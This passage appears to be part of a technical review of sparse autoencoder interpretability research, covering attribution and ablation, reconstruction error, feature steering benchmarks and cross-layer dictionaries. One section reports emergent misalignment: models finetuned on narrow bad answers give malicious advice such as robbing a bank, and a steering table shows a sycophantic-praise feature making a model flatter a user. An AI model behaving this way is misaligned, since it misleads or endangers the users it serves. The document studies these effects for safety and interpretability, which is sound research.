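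Ablation, which the one-layer study also used, measures a feature's effect directly, including nonlinear effects, but it takes a separate run for every active feature at every token. A 20-token prompt with 200 active features per token would need 4,000 runs, while a single gradient calculation gives all 4,000 attributions. The team therefore often used attribution to decide which features to ablate.

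A toy case shows how the two methods can disagree. Two features contribute 1.0 and 0.5 to a sum $z$, and the logit difference depends on $z$ in one of three ways:

| Logit difference | Attributions | Effect of ablating each alone | Effect of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to $z$ | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The amount by which $z$ exceeds 1 | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal to $z$, but capped at 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 1.0 |

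In the last row, $z$ is already above the cap, so small changes make no difference and both attributions are zero. Attention can saturate in a similar way when a head gives almost all its weight to one token. Templeton and colleagues mention a refined method, AtP*, that adjusts for this. The last row also shows a weakness of ablation, since removing the second feature alone has no effect, although it would matter if the first were absent.

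On two Sonnet prompts, the team ablated every active feature. The ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.8 with the attributions but only 0.12 with the features' activations, so on these prompts a strongly active feature was not much more likely to matter than a weakly active one.

### "John feels sad"

One of the two prompts reads: `John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels`. The researchers compared the logits of "sad" and "happy" as the next word. To give "sad" the higher logit, the model has to infer John's likely emotion from what he said.

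Two features ranked highest by both attribution and ablation. One fires when someone expresses a need for time or space to themselves, and is active from "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness, crying and grief, and is active on "John feels", before the model has written any emotion word.

Ranking the features by activation is less useful. Several of the strongest features fire on the start-of-text marker. After these, the feature for needing to be alone still ranks first, but the next two respond to "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and to the word "alone". These two describe the prompt accurately but do little to explain why the model predicts "sad".

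Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model has partly predicted an emotion by the middle layer but will continue to process what John said. The experiment does not show that the first feature produces the sadness feature. Both are in the same layer, and ablating a feature changes only later layers, so ablating the first would not change the sadness feature's value. Tracing a link between them would require a dictionary at an earlier layer.

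### Finding the steps between a question and its answer

The other prompt asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers compared "Sacramento", the correct answer, with "Albany", the model's most likely alternative. The five features with the largest ablation effects together cover the facts needed to infer the answer. They represent Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team.

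A search for strong activations would have missed most of these features. The Lakers feature ranks 70th by activation, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions are also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features.

To check whether these features mattered simply because they relate to Bryant, the researchers changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the answer. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. The features that mattered therefore depended on the question as well as the subject.

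The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other baseline tokens, they sometimes found features related to trivia questions or places in general. They suspect that these features help the model continue with a city name rather than an uninformative phrase. How important a feature appears on a given prompt may therefore depend on the baseline token.

### How widely does a feature affect the output?

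Gao and colleagues used ablation to ask whether each latent affects a few possible next tokens or nearly all of them. They ablated latents one at a time at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and recorded the change in every logit over 16 token positions, starting from the ablated one. At each position they subtracted the median change, much as the one-layer study did with logit weights. If $v$ is the resulting list of $N$ changes, their measure of spread is

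$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{\left(\sum_j |v_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

If an ablation changes $k$ of the $N$ entries by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is $k/N$. If the changes are random and follow a bell curve, the result is $2/\pi$, or about 64 percent. The latents scored 10 to 14 percent, while single coordinates of the residual stream scored 60 percent, close to the value for random changes.

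The latents' effects are therefore much more concentrated than those of coordinates, but they are not confined to a few words. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a score of 10 percent is equivalent to equal changes in 80,000 of the 800,000 entries. Doubling every entry of $v$ leaves the score unchanged, so it reflects how specific a latent's influence is, but not whether that influence is large enough to matter.

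Dictionaries with more active latents per token had more concentrated effects, but the trend reversed at 512 active latents, the setting that also produced many dense latents.

### Why loss recovered cannot be compared across sites

Ablating single latents does not show whether the dictionary as a whole preserves what the model uses. The usual test is loss recovered, which compares the harm from using the reconstruction with the harm from deleting the activation. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, report both for several sites. The table shows two of their standard SAEs for the same layer of Pythia 2.8B:

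| | MLP output, layer 4 | Residual stream, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the intact model | 1.9698 | 1.9699 |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 1.9802 | 2.1793 |
| Loss with the site deleted | 2.0460 | 13.0434 |
| Rise caused by the reconstruction | 0.0104 | 0.2094 |
| Loss recovered | 86% | 98% |
| Latents in the dictionary | 196,608 | 49,152 |
| L0 | 20.0 | 15.9 |

The residual dictionary has the better score, but using its reconstruction raises the loss 20 times as much. This increase is nearly three times the 0.0762 caused by deleting the entire MLP layer.

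The scores don't show this because deleting the stream removes everything the model has computed so far, including the token embeddings. Deleting it leaves the model with a higher loss than guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 10.8. Measured against the same rise of 11.07, the MLP's reconstruction would score 99.9 percent.

The two dictionaries also differ in sparsity and size (the stream dictionary has a quarter as many latents), so the site may not account for the whole difference in harm. But the residual score would be misleading even if the dictionaries were otherwise identical, because its denominator is 145 times as large.

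Comparisons between layers at the same site can go wrong too. Two of the team's standard SAEs for Gemma 7B have 196,608 latents each and reconstruct MLP outputs:

| | Layer 13 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the intact model | 2.5426 | 2.5426 |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 2.5601 | 3.7081 |
| Loss with the layer's output deleted | 2.5878 | 26.1114 |
| Loss recovered | 61% | 95% |

The dictionary with the higher score causes about 67 times as much harm. Deleting the MLP output in layer 27 severely damages this model, while deleting it in layer 13 has little effect.

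A score can even exceed 100 percent. One dictionary for the attention output in layer 27 scored 121 percent with an L0 that rounds to zero, so it replaced the activation with almost the same vector on every token. The researchers found that replacing this output with its average lowered the model's loss on their text, which did not exactly match Gemma's pretraining data. The score therefore doesn't show whether the dictionary found any features.

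The rise in the model's loss is easier to compare across sites because it uses the same units everywhere. Gao and colleagues translate it into the amount of compute needed to train a model with the same loss. Despite their GPT-4 dictionary's high score, using it raised the loss to that of a model trained with one tenth of GPT-4's compute. They also report KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the replacement. It can detect changes that the average loss misses, such as when the correct token's probability stays the same but the probabilities of other tokens change.

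### What does the reconstruction leave out?

A dictionary splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error, $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$. Later layers use the whole activation, including the error, which has no labelled latents. For the Sonnet dictionaries, the error could contain up to 35 percent of the variance.

In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction (described in Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*). This suggested that SAEs were systematically missing something important.

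The result depends on which random directions one uses. When two follow-up studies moved the activation along the difference between two real activations, the gap disappeared. Random noise spreads over all directions in a large space, and most of them may matter little to the model. Differences between real activations are concentrated in the directions along which the model's activations vary. The follow-ups therefore weaken the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful, although the errors still harm the model.

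To examine what the errors contain, Engels and colleagues collected about 247,000 residual activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted the matrix $M$ that best predicts the error from the activation, $\varepsilon \approx Mx$. The error left by a missing feature would be predictable in this way. If the dictionary has no latent for a unit direction $d$ orthogonal to everything else, the error is $(d \cdot x)\,d$, which is linear in $x$. A latent that ignores activations below a threshold leaves an error that no single matrix can reproduce exactly.

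About half of the error was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent across dictionaries. The SAEs' reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but this only partly explains the result. The predicted errors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, and it would have been close to 1 if the shortening were the full explanation.

Larger dictionaries with the same sparsity had less linear error, as one would expect if they found features that smaller ones had missed. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, however, the nonlinear error stayed about the same. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the nonlinear error. At other layers, this error fell slightly, though there were few dictionaries to compare. Large and small dictionaries also tended to reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

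The researchers suspect that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. The differences are small and come from a single dictionary, so they support the idea only weakly.

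However, the model uses information in the nonlinear error. When the team added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. Because the dictionary does not represent this information well, ablating latents can underestimate how much the model relies on a concept. If a latent captures only part of a signal, ablating it leaves the rest in the error, where later layers can still use it.

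A better encoder does not solve the problem. The team kept the dictionary's directions but chose the active latents with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a better combination of latents for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

### Circuits with the error left in

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used attribution to study groups of features and the connections between them. They trained dictionaries and used linear approximations to find the features that most influenced a chosen behaviour. The same kind of calculation can estimate how much one feature affects a later one, using the later feature's activation in place of the logit difference. In the "John feels sad" example, this could test whether an earlier feature for wanting to be alone contributes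 to the later sadness feature.

Integrated gradients is one way to approximate the effect of ablating a feature. It averages the gradient over several points between a baseline value and the feature's actual value, which can help when the effect is nonlinear. In the toy case with a cap at 1, ordinary attribution gives the first feature a score of zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as that feature rises from zero to its full strength, and gives the true ablation effect of 0.5.

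The circuits also contain nodes for the reconstruction errors. If $g$ is the gradient at a site, the attribution of the whole activation splits exactly into

$$x \cdot g = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot g) + b_d \cdot g + \varepsilon \cdot g$$

The last term estimates how much of the effect passes through the part the dictionary cannot explain. Leaving it out would make the circuit look more complete than it is, since the model's computation includes that part.

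Gao and colleagues credit this work with showing that SAE features can reveal sparse circuits in language models. Later circuit methods, including attribution graphs, also use its treatment of errors. However, error nodes have no interpretation, and Engels and colleagues say large error terms complicate circuit analysis.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, dictionary reconstructions of the components that feed into the layer (the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output) each predicted between 6 and 10 percent of the total error. In a circuit, one could therefore trace a small part of the error back to known features, but most of it would remain unexplained.

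## How well do residual features steer a model?

Switching a feature off shows whether the model relies on it in a given text. Steering can also set a feature to a chosen value in text where it would never activate on its own. If turning up a feature labeled "bridges" makes the model write about bridges, later layers must use that feature roughly as its label suggests.

To steer Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues encode the residual vector $x$ at the middle layer, replace one latent's activation $f_i$ with a fixed value $c$, decode the result, and add back the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. Everything except the chosen latent stays as it was:

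$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - f_i)\,d_i + \varepsilon = x + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's unit direction. The researchers do this at every token in the prompt and the answer. They express $c$ as a multiple of the highest activation the latent reached on the SAE's training data. If that maximum is 4, a factor of 10 means $c = 40$, so the procedure adds $40\,d_i$ where the latent is inactive and $37\,d_i$ where its activation is already 3.

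Most of their experiments use factors between −10 and 10 times the latent's maximum activation. A negative factor subtracts the direction, although the encoder never produces a negative activation. Interesting effects usually required values outside the latent's normal range, perhaps because related features normally fire together and steering changes only one of them. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically produces nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

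The residual stream is a convenient place to steer because every later layer reads it, so one added vector reaches them all. When several MLPs each write part of a feature, the stream contains the sum, whereas a dictionary for one MLP could change only that layer's part. Side effects are likely, though, because the vector also reaches layers that use its direction for something else. Strong steering also weakens other information in the stream. If the added vector is at right angles to the original activation vector and three times as long, the normalisation before the next layer shrinks everything else to about 32 percent of its usual size.

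### Turning features up and down in Sonnet

| Feature | Factor | Effect on Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Describes itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Errors in code | 3 | Predicts an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | Predicts the output that faulty code would give without the bug |
| Addition | 5 | Reports that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
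| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Calls a user a genius for "inventing" a well-known saying |
| AI assistant | −2 | Answers "Who are you?" as if it were a person |

The code examples are the most informative because steering does more than make the model mention a topic. With the addition feature turned up, Sonnet says that the function returns the sum of its arguments and gives an answer consistent with that mistake. With the code-error feature turned down and a marker for a new line of code at the end of the prompt, Sonnet rewrites the faulty function correctly. The researchers warn that this last result depends on the exact wording of the prompt.

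The researchers had labelled the features from the text that activates them, so the steering tests could have shown the labels to be wrong. But the researchers also chose which features, prompts and steering strengths to use, so the demonstrations do not show how often steering works for a random feature.

They also tested whether steering needed a dictionary. For seven features that steered well, they built an alternative direction from the one or two examples that had led them to the feature. They took the average residual vector on examples with the concept, subtracted the average on examples without it, and tuned the strength by hand. This simpler direction steered about as well as the feature in two cases, including gender bias. In the other five, including code errors, secrecy and sycophancy, only the feature had a useful effect.

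This comparison favours features because it includes only cases where the feature had already worked. The simple alternative also had very little data. The difference between two short prompts includes unrelated differences as well as the intended concept, and more examples would average out much of what is unrelated. Templeton and colleagues accept that the alternative might do as well or better with more data. They see the main advantage of a dictionary as suggesting directions nobody had thought to look for.

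### Side effects

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a larger test, of 29 Sonnet features related to social bias and political views. The team steered the model with each feature at factors from −20 to 20 and gave it multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, medical knowledge, social bias and political opinion.

Steering any of the 29 features by a factor between −5 and 5 did little harm to general knowledge. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply. The Golden Gate demonstration used a factor of 10, at which these other features clearly lowered accuracy.

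Within the safer range, features often affected their own topic, but many affected other topics too:

| Feature, raised from −5 to 5 | Effect on its own topic | Effect on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |

A feature specifically about immigration changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 percent, much less than the feature about abortion did. In the first row, turning up "awareness" of gender bias made the answers more biased, so a label can be right about the topic but misleading about the direction of the effect.

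The best results came from a feature for considering multiple perspectives. Raising it from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. The measurements were noisy because the team estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers. Steering altered how the model processed the question as well as how it answered. In a small comparison, prompts had side effects similar to those of steering.

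Anthropic concluded that the text that activates a feature need not match the behaviour the feature produces.

### AxBench

Neither Anthropic study systematically compared features with other ways of controlling a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did, using 500 concepts for each of four sites in the residual streams of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from automatically written labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

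For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while a method tried to work the concept into the answer. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

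Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Steering therefore scores poorly if it is too weak to introduce the concept or so strong that the text becomes incoherent. The team tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best using half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
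|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA finetuning | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns a single direction from labelled examples. Difference in means is the simple method used in the Sonnet comparison, but here it had 144 examples per concept instead of a handful. With that much data, it beat the SAE latents at all four sites. Prompting does not involve a layer, and its scores vary between columns because each site has its own concepts.

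An answer scores at least 1 unless it gets a zero on one of the three criteria, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six SAE-steered answers got a zero. ReFT-r1 can steer almost as well as finetuning with a single direction in the residual stream, so the SAEs' poor results must come from their directions, their labels or the way researchers choose among them.

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing latents with the labelled examples instead of the existing labels. For each concept, they took the latent that best distinguished text with the concept from text without it. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the chosen latents often steered the model poorly, and the average steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

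The team partly blames the labels, which often describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation for this gap between detection and steering. It distinguishes input features, which mainly track the text the model has processed, from output features, which mainly affect the text it generates next.

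They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most. This calculation is much like the one for logit weights in the one-layer study, so it leaves out all the layers between the latent and the output. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear in this list.

For the output score, they steer strongly with the latent on the neutral opening "In my experience," and find the token from the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they calculate

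$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

and subtract the corresponding value without steering. For a highly ranked token, the bracket is close to 1, so the score is roughly the probability that steering gives to a word the latent is supposed to promote.

Two latents from Gemma illustrate the difference. One in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When the researchers turned it up far enough, the model repeated "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". The other, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. When the researchers turned it up to a suitable strength, the model produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

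The first latent's label may still be correct, since the model responded as though the word "primary" were present, as the label implies. But the response fails on AxBench, which requires the generated text to contain the concept.

In random samples of 100 latents per layer, input scores were high and output scores near zero in the first half of both Gemma models. In the last third, this pattern reversed. Latents in between tended to score low on both, which matters because Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the middle of their model. A middle-layer latent may take part in the computation without corresponding to a word just read or promoting the next one. The scores also miss abstract features, since they count only matches with a list of 20 tokens.

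Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents above a minimum output score:

| Latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as tested by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The best scores approach the 0.602 and 0.580 that LoRA achieved in AxBench, though prompting still scores much higher. Choosing latents by their effect on the output accounts for most of the improvement at layer 20, so it addresses part of AxBench's negative result. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement appeared before any filtering, so something else in the procedure must have helped. One difference is that Arad and colleagues scale the steering strength to the most active latent on the current token,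 whereas Wu and colleagues scale it to the highest known activation of the latent they are steering.

The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent scored too low, while the LoRA figures include all 500 concepts. Someone who needs an excluded concept would have to find another latent or use another method.

### Better labels, and other layers

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for latents that were active in posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and inactive in others. After excluding rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each.

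On the AxBench scale, the latents for several forums came close to LoRA but fell short of prompting. A random set of latents with their original labels did about as badly as in AxBench. Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels can provide much of the improvement that Arad and colleagues got by filtering. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain probably comes from simpler concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a latent means than for controlling a product.

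Their method worked at layer 17 as well as at layer 32, even though they had tuned it only on layer 32. Results on depth differ between the other two studies. SAE latents in AxBench steered slightly better at the earlier layer of each model. In the retest by Arad and colleagues, layer 31 did best without filtering, but layer 20 did best with the strictest filter. Latents in late layers are more likely to promote words directly, but a few in the middle layers evidently steer well. All three studies used only the residual stream, so they cannot show whether it is a better place to steer than an MLP's output or neurons.

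### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

AxBench measures how well a latent can introduce a topic. Researchers at OpenAI instead used latents to find out why a model's behaviour had changed. They studied emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

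Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training. They then searched for the cause in stages:

1. They ran the model before and after finetuning on 44 test questions and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased.
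2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000.
3. They adjusted the strength for the most promising latents so that no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

The strongest of the ten fires on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from finetuned models suppressed such answers. The toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors. Several of the other latents concern sarcasm, and one of these did increase factual errors.

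This suggests how narrow training could have broad effects. During its original training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including bad ones. Activating a bad character makes the incorrect answers in the finetuning data more likely, so finetuning strengthens that character, and the model also adopts its other habits.

The latent was also useful as a warning sign. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the finetuning data was bad, even though the test questions revealed no misalignment at that level. Finetuning on little more than a hundred examples of secure code, a simple alternative to repairing the model by steering, almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code.

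Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew which behaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared two versions of a model separated by only a short period of training. A real investigation might have none of these advantages.

The finding also holds in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after such finetuning and again found latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with a single latent raised a normal model's misalignment rate to as much as 62 percent, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to their original rates. The team searched a million web documents for likely sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

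### Recovering lost facts

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, applied a similar approach to a different kind of damage. Finetuning a model on facts it did not previously know makes it worse at recalling facts it did know. The researchers finetuned three models on mixtures with between 0 and 100 percent unknown facts, and looked for latents in the middle layer's residual stream whose activation rose or fell steadily as that share grew. They then steered the worst model with one latent at a time:

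| Model | Trained on unknown facts | With the best latent | Trained on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% |

Steering with a single latent closed about 20 to 40 percent of the gap in accuracy, measured as the share of questions answered correctly, and the gains carried over to new questions. Control latents that finetuning had not affected mostly lowered accuracy. For the best latents, the model trained on known facts also got 72 to 87 percent of the recovered answers right, which suggests that some of the lost facts were still stored but had become hard to retrieve.

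The results also suggest that the ranking in the first stage of the OpenAI team's search could have missed some useful latents, although the team did find others that worked. Many of the latents whose activation had changed the most had no useful effect, and a ranking by size of change missed five of the 12 best latents. Some of the best had become less active during finetuning, so a search limited to increases would have missed them.

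Even successful steering does not show how finetuning caused the damage. The steering strengths that worked best pushed the latents far past their levels in the model trained on known facts, so the steered model recovered answers from an internal state unlike that of either finetuned model. Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that later layers may correct for a range of imprecise changes.

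## What did dictionaries spanning many layers add?

A dictionary on one layer of the residual stream cannot show which layer computed a feature or what it was computed from, and it misses anything that later layers add. For this reason, the Kobe Bryant experiment could not show whether one feature led to another. From 2024 onwards, several groups tried to address these limits with dictionaries that cover many layers.

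### Four designs

In the equations below, $r_\ell$ is a token's residual stream after layer $\ell$, $r_\ell^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream just before that layer's MLP, and $m_\ell$ is the MLP's output. The function $\phi$ keeps only a few latents active. The equations omit biases.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer. The SAE handles one layer's vector at a time and uses the same weights for all of them:

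$$f_\ell = \phi(W_e\, r_\ell) \qquad\qquad \hat r_\ell = W_d\, f_\ell$$

A latent therefore has one direction throughout the model but a separate activation in each layer. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, does the reverse. It reads all the layers together and gives each latent a single activation per token, with a different direction for each layer it rebuilds:

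$$f = \phi\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^\ell\, r_\ell\Big) \qquad\qquad \hat r_\ell = W_d^\ell\, f$$

A transcoder covers only one layer, but researchers usually train one for every layer and use them as a set. It reads what the MLP reads and predicts what the MLP writes:

$$f_\ell = \phi(W_e^\ell\, r_\ell^{\text{mid}}) \qquad\qquad \hat m_\ell = W_d^\ell\, f_\ell$$

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent also reads the stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

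$$f_\ell = \phi(W_e^\ell\, r_\ell^{\text{mid}}) \qquad\qquad \hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_d^{k \to \ell}\, f_k$$

Suppose the first MLP of a four-layer model writes a feature into the stream, and the feature is still there at the end. The number of latents needed depends on what the later MLPs do to it:

| Dictionary | Later MLPs leave it alone | Each later MLP strengthens it | The third MLP moves it to a new direction |
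|---|---|---|---|
| A separate SAE on each layer's stream | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Multi-layer SAE | 1, active in four layers | 1, active in four layers | 2, each active in two layers |
| Crosscoder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A separate transcoder for each MLP | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are the smallest possible numbers, and training may not reach them. Using fewer latents can also hide steps in the computation. When each of the four MLPs strengthens the feature, four transcoder latents correctly represent the four steps, but the cross-layer transcoder attributes all four contributions to what it read in the first layer.

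### Do latents follow features through the layers?

Like Yun and colleagues, Lawson and colleagues expected features to persist from layer to layer, so that a latent in their multi-layer SAE would switch on at some layer and stay on. They trained these SAEs mainly on Pythia models and measured how each latent's activation was distributed across layers. Over ten million tokens, most latents were active in several layers, but on any one token a latent was usually active in only one layer.

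They summarised this with the variance of the layer number. A latent that fires in layer 2 on half of its tokens and in layer 4 on the rest has a variance of 1 over all tokens but 0 on each token. If it fired equally in both layers on every token, both variances would be 1. In the trained SAEs, a latent's variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10 percent of its variance over all tokens.

Lawson and colleagues conclude that representations drift as they pass through the model. The TopK rule may also contribute, because it keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer. A feature could therefore remain in the residual stream even when stronger latents displace its own. Translating every layer's vectors into coordinates closer to those of the last layer only modestly increased the spread of single-token activations across layers.

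Crosscoders allow a feature's direction to drift across layers, because they identify the feature by when it is active. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on all the residual layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder achieved a much lower loss, which shows that the layers share a lot of structure. But each crosscoder latent needs weights for all 18 layers, and at large budgets the crosscoder took about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

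Most of the dictionary's features were strongest in one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still changed substantially, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. These results are consistent with cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute one feature together, but one layer could also compute the whole feature and the next amplify it.

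The same team trained a crosscoder to read the stream just before an MLP and rebuild both that stream and the MLP's output. Some of its latents were features found only in the stream, some only in the output, and some in both. The output-only features should be the ones the MLP has newly computed. One of them responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest input features each respond to one of these words in particular contexts. Features found in both places often had quite different directions in each, so the MLP may pass on many features while changing only their direction.

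In 2026, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, questioned whether crosscoder latents really combine layers. They trained crosscoders on eight layers and deleted one layer's vector at a time from the input. If $S_\ell$ is the average relative change in a latent's activation when layer $\ell$ is missing, their measure is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}$$

The result is 8 if all eight layers matter equally and 1 if only one matters. It is about 1.8 for a latent that loses 90 percent of its activation when one layer is left out and 10 percent when each of the others is left out in turn. The average was about 2, so the latents depended on only one or two layers. The same calculation with the lengths of the decoder directions gave more than 7, so the latents wrote to nearly all the layers.

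This is not necessarily a failure. If a feature stays in the residual stream for eight layers, reading it once is enough to rebuild it at all eight, and cross-layer transcoders read only one layer by design. But it makes decoder lengths poor evidence that several layers jointly compute a feature.

Demou and colleagues changed the design in two ways. They tied each latent's weights in different layers together, and they randomly hid 5 percent of the layer inputs during training. With both changes, the average on Pythia 410M roughly doubled. With tied weights alone, it stayed near 2. The table shows how well latents from each dictionary recognised labelled categories of text, as an average F1 score over six tasks:

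| Dictionary | GPT-2 small | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1.4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 65.7 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 67.6 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Tied weights | 78.3 | 74.3 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Tied weights and hidden layers | 73.5 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Demou and colleagues present the new design as a way to find features that span layers. But on every model, the version that depends on more layers scores lower than the one that only ties the weights, so the better classification must come mostly from tying the weights rather than from combining more layers.

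### From rebuilding the stream to replacing the MLP

Crosscoders and multi-layer SAEs show where features appear, but they do not directly explain how an MLP turns some features into others. An SAE feature usually affects many neurons, and each neuron's response also depends on the rest of its input. So the link between a feature before the MLP and one after it changes from text to text.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders to avoid this problem. Suppose latent $i$ of one transcoder has decoder direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ of a later one has encoder direction $e_j$. On the same token, and ignoring normalisation, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is

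$$f_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $f_i$ depends on the text, but the product in brackets depends only on the weights. If the product is 0.5, an activation of 3 always contributes 1.5. Researchers can therefore study the connections between features separately from which features are active in a given text.

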